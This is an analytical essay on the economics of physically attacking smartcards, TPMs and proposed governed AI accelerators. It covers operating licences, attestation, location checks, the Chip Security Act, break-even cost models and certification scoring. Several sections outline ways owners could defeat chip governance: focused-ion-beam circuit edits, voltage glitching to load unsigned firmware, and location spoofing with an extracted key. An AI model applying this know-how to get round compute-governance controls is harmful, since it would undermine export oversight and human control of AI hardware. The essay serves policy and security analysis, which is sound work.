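# Smartcards, TPMs and governed AI accelerators: how the economics of physical attack differ

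## What smartcards, TPMs and governed AI accelerators protect

A smartcard is a card with a small security chip that stores secret keys and computes with them. Bank cards, phone SIMs and pay-TV subscriber cards are common examples. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip in a computer, or sometimes a block inside a larger chip, that stores keys and signs statements about which software the computer started. Researchers and legislators have proposed comparable protections for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. A governed accelerator has a built-in mechanism that limits or reports on its use under a rule its owner may want to evade, such as a ban on moving the chip to China.

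Laboratories have broken smartcards and TPMs that carried official security certificates. Christopher Tarnovsky's 2010 break of an Infineon TPM chip is a well-known case. Some people therefore expect any lock on an AI chip to fail too, since even certified chips built only for security have been broken.

Some certified chips have been broken, but this predicts little without knowing which chips they were and what they held. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes many of the tamper-resistant devices on the market as insecure, but says the best cryptographic modules in banking and government withstand every known type of physical attack. One was the IBM 4758, a module for banks with a sensing membrane around its core. Cutting the membrane triggered the erasure of the keys. Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000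 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware. They did find flaws that could leak keys and PINs, but these were in the commands that the module's banking software accepted. The US government's FIPS 140 certification scheme had four levels. The 4758 met the highest, but experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack.

### What a smartcard and a TPM hold

A bank card uses a secret key to produce a code for each payment, which the bank checks. A SIM holds the key that identifies a subscriber to the phone network, and a pay-TV card holds keys that unscramble channels. The issuer gives the chip to a customer and loses physical control of it for years. An attacker who reads out the key can make a working copy of the card and use it for whatever that account can buy or watch. Bank customers generally want the key to stay on the card, and the attacker is a thief, but a pay-TV subscriber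 may be glad to buy a copy from a pirate.

A TPM sits in a laptop or server held by its owner or the owner's employer. It can withhold a disk-encryption key until the right software has started, which protects the data if someone steals the machine. It also holds a key for remote attestation, which it uses to sign statements about the machine's identity and software that can be checked from a distance. Here the owner may be the adversary. Many multiplayer games rely on TPMs to stop players cheating, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. An attacker who defeats the TPM can read the disk or sign false statements about the machine. The attacker does not always need to touch the TPM. According to *Tamper Resistance*, some systems copy the disk key into main memory after the user enters the correct password,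 and anyone who can read that memory then has the key.

Engineers sort physical attacks on such chips by how far the attacker goes into the package. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and relies on measuring the chip's power use, timing or radio emissions, or on disturbing its power supply or clock. A semi-invasive attack exposes the silicon but makes no electrical contact with the circuit; the attacker may disturb it with light, for instance. An invasive attack opens the package and reads or alters the circuit itself, often with a focused ion beam (FIB), a laboratory tool that images, cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale. The equipment generally becomes more expensive in that order, and the risk of destroying the chip rises.

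### What an accelerator would have to protect

The design in the CNAS report puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) is valid and up to date and, where a rule requires it, that the chip has a current operating licence. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip. Such a module could serve five functions:

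- An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission without which the accelerator stops working.
- Remote attestation does for an accelerator what it does for a computer with a TPM.
- Location verification checks where the chip is, for instance by timing its signed replies to known servers.
- Usage metering counts how much computation the chip has done, so that a developer can credibly report a training run above some legal threshold.
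- Weight protection keeps a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, encrypted everywhere except inside the chip.

These functions depend to different degrees on confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means nobody can read a secret out of the chip, and integrity means nobody can change the chip's behavior by altering its data, code or circuits.

| Device or function | What must stay secret in the chip | What must stay unaltered |
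|---|---|---|
| Smartcard | The card's key | The program that restricts use of the key |
| TPM | Storage and signing keys | The record of which software started |
| Operating licence | Nothing, if the chip only verifies signatures | The issuer's public key, the chip's identity, the clock or counter that decides expiry, the circuit that blocks computation |
| Remote attestation | The signing key | The code that measures firmware and software |
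| Location verification | The signing key | The tie between that key and the processor |
| Usage metering | The key that signs the reports | The counter and its stored total |
| Weight protection | The decryption key and the weights | The firmware that stops decrypted weights from leaving |

The operating licence differs from the other things these devices protect because it need not depend on a secret stored in the chip. The manufacturer or a regulator signs each licence with a private key that stays on its own premises. The chip carries only the matching public key, which can verify a licence but cannot produce one. An attacker who read every bit stored in the chip would learn nothing that helps to forge a licence. To keep an unlicensed accelerator running, they would have to change the stored public key, the counter or the blocking circuit itself. A design loses this advantage if the chip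 shares a secret with the issuer. Licences also lapse unless new ones arrive, so an owner cannot avoid a shutdown by disconnecting the chip from the network, as they could if it relied on a remote off-switch.

Attestation depends much more on secrecy. The chip computes a digest, a short fingerprint, of the software it has loaded and signs it together with a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier compares the digest with a list of approved ones. If an attacker extracts the signing key, any computer can produce valid attestations in that chip's name while the real accelerator runs any software its owner chooses.

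Location verification has the same weakness. A server sends a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time *t*. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance *d* from the server satisfies *d* ≤ *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres, or within about 100 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Network delays loosen the bound but cannot make a distant chip look near. However, someone who steals the chip's key can use it on an ordinary server in a permitted country, which answers on time while the accelerator is somewhere else. If the security module can be detached from the processor, the same deception is possible without stealing a key.

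Metering needs secrecy only for the key that signs the reports. The owner may know the count but must not be able to lower it. Weight protection is the opposite case and the closest to a smartcard. The attacker wants information, needs to obtain it only once, and has no use for the chip afterwards. The attacker may also be someone other than the chip's owner, such as a data-centre employee or a thief, in which case the owner wants the protection to hold.

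*Tamper Resistance* notes that systems needing only integrity and availability can sometimes do without tamper resistance by running the same transactions on several servers and letting them vote. This helps little with governed accelerators because one owner may control all the machines, so integrity has to come from the chip or from inspectors who examine it.

Many laboratory attacks on smartcards extract secrets, so they are directly relevant to attestation, location verification and weight protection. They are less directly relevant to an operating licence. To defeat a licence, an attacker must alter the chip and keep it working, unless a software flaw offers an easier method.

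### What current accelerators have

Accelerators already on sale include some of these mechanisms. Secure boot lets a chip run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Confidential computing isolates and encrypts a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. CNAS found many of the necessary features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and noted that some commercial products already use hardware operating licences. It also warned that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, such as an owner with a laboratory. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms could reach adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work. It proposed starting with licences in firmware, then making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, and only later aiming for chips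 that need few inspections.

Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, has gone furthest in tracking where its chips are. Its Fleet Intelligence service uses a software agent on the customer's servers to send operating data to Nvidia's cloud. According to Nvidia's technical description, the service can also confirm cryptographically that a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip is genuine and its configuration has not been tampered with, but it can only monitor the older Hopper chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service assesses location from server data and communication delays. At launch, customers could choose whether to install it, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted as a limit. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia's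 statement at the time that its GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most accelerators are) contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. By that account, Nvidia's chips had no built-in operating licence.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further. It will require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, and the records will feed audits by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia says the tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The arrangement works mainly as an inventory. A smuggler's customer has no reason to install the agent, so the evidence of smuggling is a chip missing from the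 records of the firm that bought it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026, and by July legislators were trying to attach it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described that step as an escalation in the technology rivalry with China. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December. The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. Congressional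 leaders had not yet released the final text, which Faisal expected within days.

The March version is therefore the best guide to the content, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits qualify. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, and one would be enough. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting, lists facility inspections, company attestations (a firm's statements, not cryptographic attestations) and location signals that a GPU sends when it comes online. The department could satisfy the law with inspections and paperwork, without putting a lock on any chip.

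The timetable also favours existing techniques. Commerce would have one year from enactment, up from 180 days in the 2025 version, to require a mechanism for exported chips, using methods "feasible and appropriate" at enactment. Stronger mechanisms would wait for an assessment due within two years, and Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them. A separate rule, due within a year, would require companies to report chips whose location the mechanism fails to confirm, along with evidence of tampering or spoofing. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, rightly objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. A firm could move incriminating hardware before the inspectors arrive, in which case making chips tamper-evident would help little.

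Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether any of this can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's recollection is thin evidence by itself, but it fits well with Nvidia's decision two weeks later to impose location checks on its own customers. It is also now hard to call software that monitors 100,000 GPUs "untested".

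Those GPUs belong to customers who cooperate, however, and tracking them is much easier than resisting an owner who opens the chip. Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would make the harder task a legal requirement. Operating an advanced GPU would require a licence, verified before the chip could connect. Whether the history of broken smartcards predicts how such a lock would fare depends on six factors: the value of one unlocked chip, the number of chips an attacker must open, whether a break can be reused on other devices, whether compromised keys and chips can be revoked, the chip's size and manufacturing generation, and the attacker's motive.

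## Fixed cost, cost per device and the number of chips to be opened

An attacker meets two kinds of cost. The fixed cost is what it takes to find and develop an attack the first time. The cost per device is what it takes to repeat the attack on one more chip. Whether a physical attack on accelerators pays depends on both, on how many chips survive it, and on how many chips the attacker wants. With

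- *n* the number of chips attempted,
- *F* the fixed cost,
- *c* the cost per device,
- *y* the yield, the share of attacked chips that end up unlocked and still working,
- *U* the worth of one unlocked chip, and
- *L* the worth of the same chip left locked,

the attacker's net gain is

*n*(*yU* − *L* − *c*) − *F*.

The attacker gives up *L* on every attempt, whether or not it succeeds. *L* is close to zero for a smuggled chip that nobody will license, and high for a chip that its owner could keep using or resell within the rules. The margin per chip is *yU* − *L* − *c*. If it is positive, the attack breaks even at *n* = *F*/(*yU* − *L* − *c*). If it is zero or negative, attacking more chips never recovers the fixed cost.

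Suppose the fixed cost is $50 million and an unlocked accelerator is worth $30,000. Like all the numbers in the table, these are assumptions used to illustrate the calculation.

| Case | *y* | *c* | *L* | Margin per chip | Chips to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.8 | $5,000 | $0 | $19,000 | about 2,630 |
| Cheaper to repeat | 0.8 | $800 | $0 | $23,200 | about 2,160 |
| Dearer to repeat | 0.8 | $20,000 | $0 | $4,000 | 12,500 |
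| More chips ruined | 0.3 | $5,000 | $0 | $4,000 | 12,500 |
| Locked chip still useful | 0.8 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 | 12,500 |
| Too dear to repeat | 0.8 | $25,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | never |

The cost per device has little effect on the break-even number of chips until it comes close to *yU*, here $24,000. Cutting it from $5,000 to $800 lowers that number by less than a fifth, so a designer gains little by making each chip cost a few thousand dollars to open. At $25,000, which is more than *yU*, the attack loses money however many chips the attacker opens. But an attacker with enough chips can always spread the fixed cost, and $50 million spread over 100,000 chips is only $500 each.

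The same formula applies to copied pay-TV cards, but with very different numbers. The pirate opens one card, extracts a key that other cards share, and sells copies, so *n* counts copies, not opened chips. If the first break costs $1 million, each copy costs $20 to make and customers pay $150, the pirate breaks even near 7,700 cards. That is more units than in the accelerator's base case, but the pirate has spent only about $1.15 million by then, and each further copy needs only a blank card. The accelerator attacker has spent $63 million at break-even and must still perform a delicate operation on every further chip.

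### How smartcard certification scores the two costs

Smartcard evaluators already keep these costs apart. They work under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing product security, whose general method for rating the effort of an attack treats finding the attack and using it as one task. The smartcard industry and European certification bodies wrote their own version, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), which rates the two separately. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, also points out this difference in its slides on the method. The European Union's certification scheme adopted the text as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's version-tracking page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*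 (2024), lists this second version as the applicable one, in a final copy dated 16 December 2025.

Identification is the work of creating an attack and demonstrating it on the product. It produces a script, a step-by-step description that someone else could follow. Exploitation is the work of using that script to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA explains that the split exists because people who rely on certificates need to know what an attack costs once somebody has published the script online.

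Evaluators score six factors in each phase and add up all the points.

| Factor | Range | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour to over a month | 0–5 | 0–8 |
| Expertise | Layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public documents to designs that only a few people know | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 to more than 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
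| Equipment | None to several kinds of bespoke machine | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Special samples with protections off or keys known | Freely available to closely guarded | 0–9 | Not allowed |

In exceptional cases, an attack that takes more than four months scores 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation. A product with a total of 31 or more points gets the highest rating, which means it resists attackers with "High" attack potential. A total of 25 to 30 is rated Moderate, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, and 16 to 20 Basic, while a product below 16 gets no rating. Evaluators may also judge a step "not practical", which directly gives the product a High rating.

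The equipment scale classifies tools mainly by purchase price. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those from €10,000 to €200,000 are specialised, and those above €200,000 are bespoke. A high-end FIB counts as bespoke and a low-end one as specialised.

The rules treat a shared secret as a special case. If the first attack yields a master key common to all copies of the product, the exploitation phase generally earns no points, because the script already contains the key. Pay-TV pirates are in this position, and their cost per device is near zero.

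However, the final rating combines the effort of identifying an attack with the effort of repeating it, which the method scores separately. An attack could reach 31 points on identification alone: 5 for time, 7 for expertise, 9 for knowledge, 3 for samples and 7 for equipment. A product could then earn the top rating even though this attack, once developed, opened every other copy with no further effort. Another product could reach 31 points with much of the effort needed again for each copy. A buyer who sees only the rating cannot tell these products apart, and for an accelerator the difference may decide whether an attack is worthwhile.

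The method also gives little weight to ruined chips. Evaluators count samples because some attacks work only part of the time or destroy chips, but an attack that uses fewer than ten chips earns no points for samples. That threshold is sensible for cards that cost almost nothing. In the accelerator's base case, if one attempt in nine succeeded, each attempt would bring in an average of $3,333 and cost $5,000, so the attack would lose money however many chips were opened.

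Exploitation points cover only one further device, so the score does not depend on the size of the fleet. The method also assumes that the first attacker shares everything with the second. ENISA calls this a worst case that may not hold among rival criminal groups. The assumption probably would hold for a state that develops an attack in one laboratory and repeats it in another.

### The 2010 Infineon break

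Tarnovsky's break of an Infineon chip, which he presented at the Black Hat security conference in February 2010, is one of the few invasive attacks with public figures for both the fixed cost and the cost per device. The chip belonged to a family that Infineon sold for TPMs and other products. Tarnovsky took sample chips apart to learn the layout, then used a focused ion beam (FIB) to get past the protective mesh on an intact chip and read unencrypted data as it moved through the processor.

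Reports differ on how long this took. Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* and CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* both give six months, while Wilson's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010) gives about nine. Either is longer than a certification laboratory would normally spend. ENISA puts testing a new chip at about three person-months and expects evaluators to estimate anything beyond that.

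According to Route Fifty, the reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially, and once Tarnovsky had worked out the technique, he could reach the data in another chip in six or seven hours. He had bought practice chips in bulk for pennies each. He told Wilson that he went through many chips and needles, that microscope time cost $350 an hour, and that the work took so long mainly because he was still learning.

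Nearly all of this was fixed cost: the months of work, the practice chips, most of the needles and the learning. The six or seven hours recur with each chip. If the whole session used rented time at $350 an hour, each further chip would have cost between $2,100 and $2,450, and their combined cost would have passed the $200,000 after about 90 chips.

The first break cost nearly 90 times as much as a repeat, but the two receive similar numbers of certification points. If Tarnovsky used between 30 and 99 practice chips, a high-end FIB and no confidential documents, the current table gives 17 points for finding the attack (5 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for samples and 5 for equipment) and 13 for repeating it (3 for time, 4 for expertise and 6 for equipment). The total of 30 is one short of High, and using just over 100 practice chips would have added the missing point. The scores are useful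 for ranking products, but they can't be used in the break-even formula.

Infineon defended itself at the time with an argument about the cost per device. Joerg Borchert, who ran the company's chip-card and security division, told CBS News, "The risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer." The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the TPM standard, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible given enough time, equipment, know-how and money.

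The argument was sound for TPMs. The market research firm IDC estimated that as many as 100 million computers contained one. If Infineon had made all of those TPMs, opening them at six and a half hours each would have taken one machine about 74,000 years. The argument was weaker for the rest of the chip family. Tarnovsky said the technique would also work on related chips in satellite-TV equipment and the Xbox 360 games console, where a pirate might need to open only one.

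The case is limited as evidence about accelerators for two reasons. Tarnovsky only read data, whereas someone defeating an operating licence would have to keep an altered chip running. And although the case provides a fixed cost and a rough cost per device, none of the three accounts gives the yield, the share of chips that survived. Wilson reports only that Tarnovsky got in without making the chip fail.

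### Billions of cards, millions of accelerators

Manufacturers ship far more smartcards than accelerators. ABI Research's *Smart Card Shipments to Reach 8.46 Billion by 2030* reports that 4.08 billion SIMs shipped in 2025, about an eighth of them built into the device, along with 2.94 billion payment cards and nearly 650 million government identity cards. Together, these come to more than 7.6 billion chips in one year.

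Estimates of the accelerator fleet usually measure computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the total in January, in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. Newer chips do the work of several H100s, so the number of physical chips differs from that total. Power draw gives a rough estimate of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, says the chips the group tracks would draw over 10 gigawatts. At an assumed average of 1,000 watts each, that is about ten million chips.

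The fleet has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU accelerators, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts sales of Nvidia's A100, an earlier data-centre chip, at about 148,000 in the first quarter of 2022, but that estimate covers only part of the quarter.

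A larger fleet helps the attacker when a break can be copied, because every card in circulation adds to the payoff and almost nothing to the work. A break that earned one dollar per card would earn $2.94 billion across a single year's payment cards. If the attacker must open each chip, a larger fleet helps the defender, because each extra chip adds the same number of hours of work.

However, an accelerator attacker needs only enough chips for the job they have in mind, not the whole fleet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives two examples of how many that can be. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. In the base case, an attacker with DeepSeek's cluster would fall short of break-even,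 while one with Meta's would pass it easily.

The number of chips an attacker must open to get a given amount of computing power also falls as each generation packs more into one chip. Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs had the computing power of 2 million H100s, so about 6,400 of them would match Meta's 16,000 H100s. Opening fewer chips takes less work, so any plan that relies on the number of chips to deter an attacker has to allow for this decline.

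### Whether invasive attacks scale

People often argue that a state could open a few accelerators but never enough to matter. Ansari (2026) does so in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms. He divides adversaries into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states, and accepts that states with failure-analysis laboratories can edit circuits with a FIB. But he argues that such attacks "do not scale", and that editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for highly capable actors. He considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the more serious threat from a state, because it would affect a whole production run.

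Petrie and Aarne propose a governed accelerator in which a separate processor checks how the chip is used, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. They think nation states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the marginal cost per device is difficult to estimate. In their view, whether a hardware attack scales depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each modification takes. They say it also depends on the attacker's purpose, since stealing data might require compromising only one device, while getting round a licence might require compromising thousands or millions.

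Ansari gives no cost figures for his claim, and arithmetic counts against it. *Tamper Resistance* puts the rent of a FIB at about $100 an hour. If one accelerator needs eight hours, somewhat longer than Tarnovsky's chip needed, the machine time costs $800. Ten machines running day and night would process 30 chips a day and finish 10,000 in about 333 days, for $8 million in rent. At the assumed yield and value, the unlocked chips would be worth $240 million.

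Skilled labour raises the cost per device, but not enough to make the attack unprofitable. ENISA notes that few people can operate such machines well and that customers often hire the operator with the machine. Ten thousand chips at eight hours each would take 80,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 40 operators. If an operator also costs $100 an hour, the cost per device rises to $1,600, still far below the $24,000 at which the attack stops being profitable.

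Opening a million chips in a year would take over 900 machines and nearly 4,000 operators. That would be hard to hide and perhaps hard to staff, although Petrie and Aarne imagine a state openly breaking a treaty and then putting thousands of technical experts to work on finding flaws. So "does not scale" fairly describes machine time for millions of chips, but not for the thousands that Ansari mentions.

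The difficulty of the edit itself could make the attack uneconomic even across thousands of chips. The eight hours are an assumption based on a small security chip from 2010, and the finer features of a modern accelerator may require more precision and more time. Invasive attacks can also destroy the chip (*Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance*, Cambridge slides, 2011). An attacker who wants to defeat a licence needs the chip to work afterwards, so each destroyed chip is a total loss. At a yield of 0.3, the attacker would also have to obtain more than 33,000 accelerators to end up with 10,000 working ones.

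Yield falls quickly if one chip needs many edits. If each edit succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the chip, the yield after *k* edits is 0.99^*k*, or about 90% for 10 edits and 37% for 100. In the base case, the attack stops being profitable at about 180 edits per chip, even if the extra edits take no time.

One design that Ansari reviews would exploit this by scattering perhaps 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each checking the licence and controlling a circuit the chip needs. An attacker who had to disable every block, at five minutes each, would need 833 hours and $83,000 of machine time per chip, and almost no chip would survive. The benefit disappears if the blocks depend on a common signal that one edit can defeat. Ansari also doubts that blocks this small have room for protection against voltage disturbances and power measurements, so the design might lead attackers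 to replace the FIB with a cheaper method.

The more general worry is that a cheaper method may exist, because the cost of invasive attacks matters only if nothing easier works. Petrie and Aarne describe how a brief voltage disturbance during start-up, a well-known weakness in devices not protected against it, can make the chip accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. ENISA classes a workstation for producing such disturbances as standard equipment, which means it costs no more than €10,000. With such a tool, both the fixed cost and the cost per device could be a small fraction of the figures assumed here.

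The number of chips in each enclosure also matters, because an attacker pays per enclosure opened. Petrie and Aarne note that one enclosure could hold a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack, and that larger ones are probably quicker to design and deploy. But if a rack of 72 accelerators shares one enclosure, and opening it disables the only protection, a $100,000 attack costs less than $1,400 per accelerator. A designer who wants every additional chip to raise the attacker's cost has to give each chip its own protection.

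The available evidence supports Petrie and Aarne's caution more than Ansari's confidence. The yield of a repeated edit on a current accelerator would settle the matter, but neither paper reports it. Until somebody measures it, designers of governance schemes should not assume that physical attacks will stop at a handful of chips.

### Whether AI lowers the fixed cost

*Tamper Resistance* reports that anyone can now rent the equipment to reverse engineer a chip and buy software that reconstructs its circuit from images, but that skilled reverse engineers are scarce. Tarnovsky's remark that learning took most of his time also suggests that skill is the main constraint. AI systems that could identify circuit blocks in images, infer what they do and propose where to attack would ease this shortage and lower *F*.

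ENISA already lists machine learning among the methods for extracting keys from a chip's power use or radio emissions. The attacker trains a model on a device whose keys they know and then applies it to the target. Reconstructing an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors is a larger task. How far AI would cut the cost of that task is uncertain, but a large reduction seems plausible because so much of the work is analysis.

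AI has less scope to reduce the cost per device, because someone still has to open each package and a beam still has to remove and deposit material at a limited rate. AI could help align the machine, replace some operators and spot mistakes early enough to improve the yield. In the example above, replacing every operator would save $800 a chip, but the machine time would still cost $800.

A lower fixed cost therefore matters most where repeating the attack is already cheap. If *F* fell tenfold, the pay-TV pirate would break even at about 770 cards instead of 7,700. The accelerator attacker in the base case would need about 263 chips instead of 2,630, so much smaller organisations could attempt the attack. But if the cost per device were $25,000, the attacker would lose $1,000 on every chip even if AI did all the reverse engineering for free.

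## What one unlocked chip is worth

The $30,000 value assumed earlier for an unlocked accelerator was a round number. Rents and prices from 2026 support values from about $29,000 to more than $400,000, depending on the date, who wants the chip and what else they could buy. A broken smartcard is usually worth far less, and its issuer can partly control its value.

### Smartcards

A smartcard is worth whatever an attacker can get from the issuer's system with its key. A SIM can be worth nothing because, as *Tamper Resistance* points out, people who hack their own SIM gain only the ability to charge calls to their own account. A bank card exposes one account, so if the bank allows $1,000 of spending before it investigates, the attacker can take $1,000. A pay-TV subscription at an assumed $40 a month is worth $960 to a viewer over two years, although a pirate has to charge much less for a copy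 that may stop working.

Pay-TV cards attracted serious attackers partly because some viewers had no legal alternative. Satellite signals covered all of Europe, but operators had usually bought film rights for only one or two countries and could not sell cards elsewhere. When *Star Trek* was encrypted in 1993, Germans who had watched it on British satellite channels could not subscribe. These sales restrictions created a black market, as export controls later did for accelerators.

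Small sums per transaction can also add up. In early 1995 a fraudster cloned a card that gave Portuguese farmers a rebate on fuel. Petrol stations joined the scheme and registered other customers' purchases to the bogus cards in return for a share. The fraud reportedly brought in about $30 million. Assuming a rebate of $10 per sale, that is three million sales, and no single sale would have justified an attack on a chip. The issuer could have made each copy less valuable by limiting how much fuel one card could claim. An accelerator's maker has no such control, because the chip's value comes from the computing it does.

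### Accelerators

An operating licence can deny an owner the use of the chip, so removing it is worth what the chip would earn in use. With

- *r* the rent per hour at the start,
- *u* the share of hours for which someone rents the chip,
- *g* the yearly fall in rents,
- *k* the yearly cost of power and hosting,
- *T* the remaining life in years, and
- *d* the discount rate,

the value of the chip's remaining life is

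*V* = Σ [8,760 *u r* (1 − *g*)^(*t*−1) − *k*] / (1 + *d*)^*t*, summed over years *t* = 1 to *T*,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Nvidia's B300, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation, had an implied rent of $10.85 an hour on 28 November, against $9.52 for the slightly older B200, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H100's history suggests how fast rents fall. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that its rent fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.81 in December 2025, or by about a third each year.

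Suppose the B300's rental price follows the same path, and the chip is rented out 70% of the time, costs $5,000 a year to power and host, and lasts four years. It earns about $61,500 after costs in the first year and $14,700 in the fourth. At a discount rate of 10%, the four years of earnings total $117,000. The other rows change one or two of these assumptions.

| Case | Value of remaining life |
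|---|---|
| B300 at $10.85 an hour | $117,000 |
| Rents stay level for four years | $195,000 |
| Rents halve at once | $51,000 |
| The same B300 two years later, with two years left | $34,000 |
| B200 at $9.52 an hour | $101,000 |
| B200 at $3.68 an hour, SemiAnalysis' figure for April 2026 | $29,000 |

The two B200 rows come from different indexes, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the change, but rents have clearly risen. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market summary, cites an index on which the B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. It says a cloud firm recovers the cost of a chip in about nine months at that level.

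Such rents may not last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of AI tokens, the units of text in which developers sell their models' output, fell. Rents cannot keep rising for long if the work done on the chips sells for less. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers see signs that startups have rented too much capacity. The rent also pays for the rest of the server, including its memory and networking. For these reasons, $117,000 is a generous estimate of what a B300 will earn for a commercial owner.

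If an unlocked chip is worth $117,000 and the other base-case assumptions stay the same, the attacker breaks even at about 560 chips, down from 2,630 in the earlier calculation.

### Other ways to get the computing power

Nobody will pay $117,000 for an unlocked B300 if another one costs $80,000. The cheapest other way to get the same computing power therefore limits what unlocking a chip is worth.

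For a buyer in the United States, an unlocked chip is worth its purchase price. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports Chinese prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price, which puts the US price at roughly $570,000 to $680,000. A B300 server normally holds eight chips, so each chip costs about $71,000 to $85,000, including its share of the server. Temple 8's *The Architecture of the Future*, an investor newsletter and so a weaker source, gives a price of $40,000 for the B200 chip alone in late 2025.

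A Chinese company that cannot legally buy a B300 can get computing power by other routes. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much China had obtained by each route, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Route | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
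| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |

Over 450,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited by Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Tavenner does not name the source, which is probably Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate for those two years is 466,000 chips, with a 90% range of 211,000 to 1.09 million. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 looks like a closer match, but it is in H100 equivalents and represents fewer physical chips.

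Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first took the roughly 157,000 chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, and scaled that number up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This detection rate is largely a guess, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The second estimate multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the likely sales of each.

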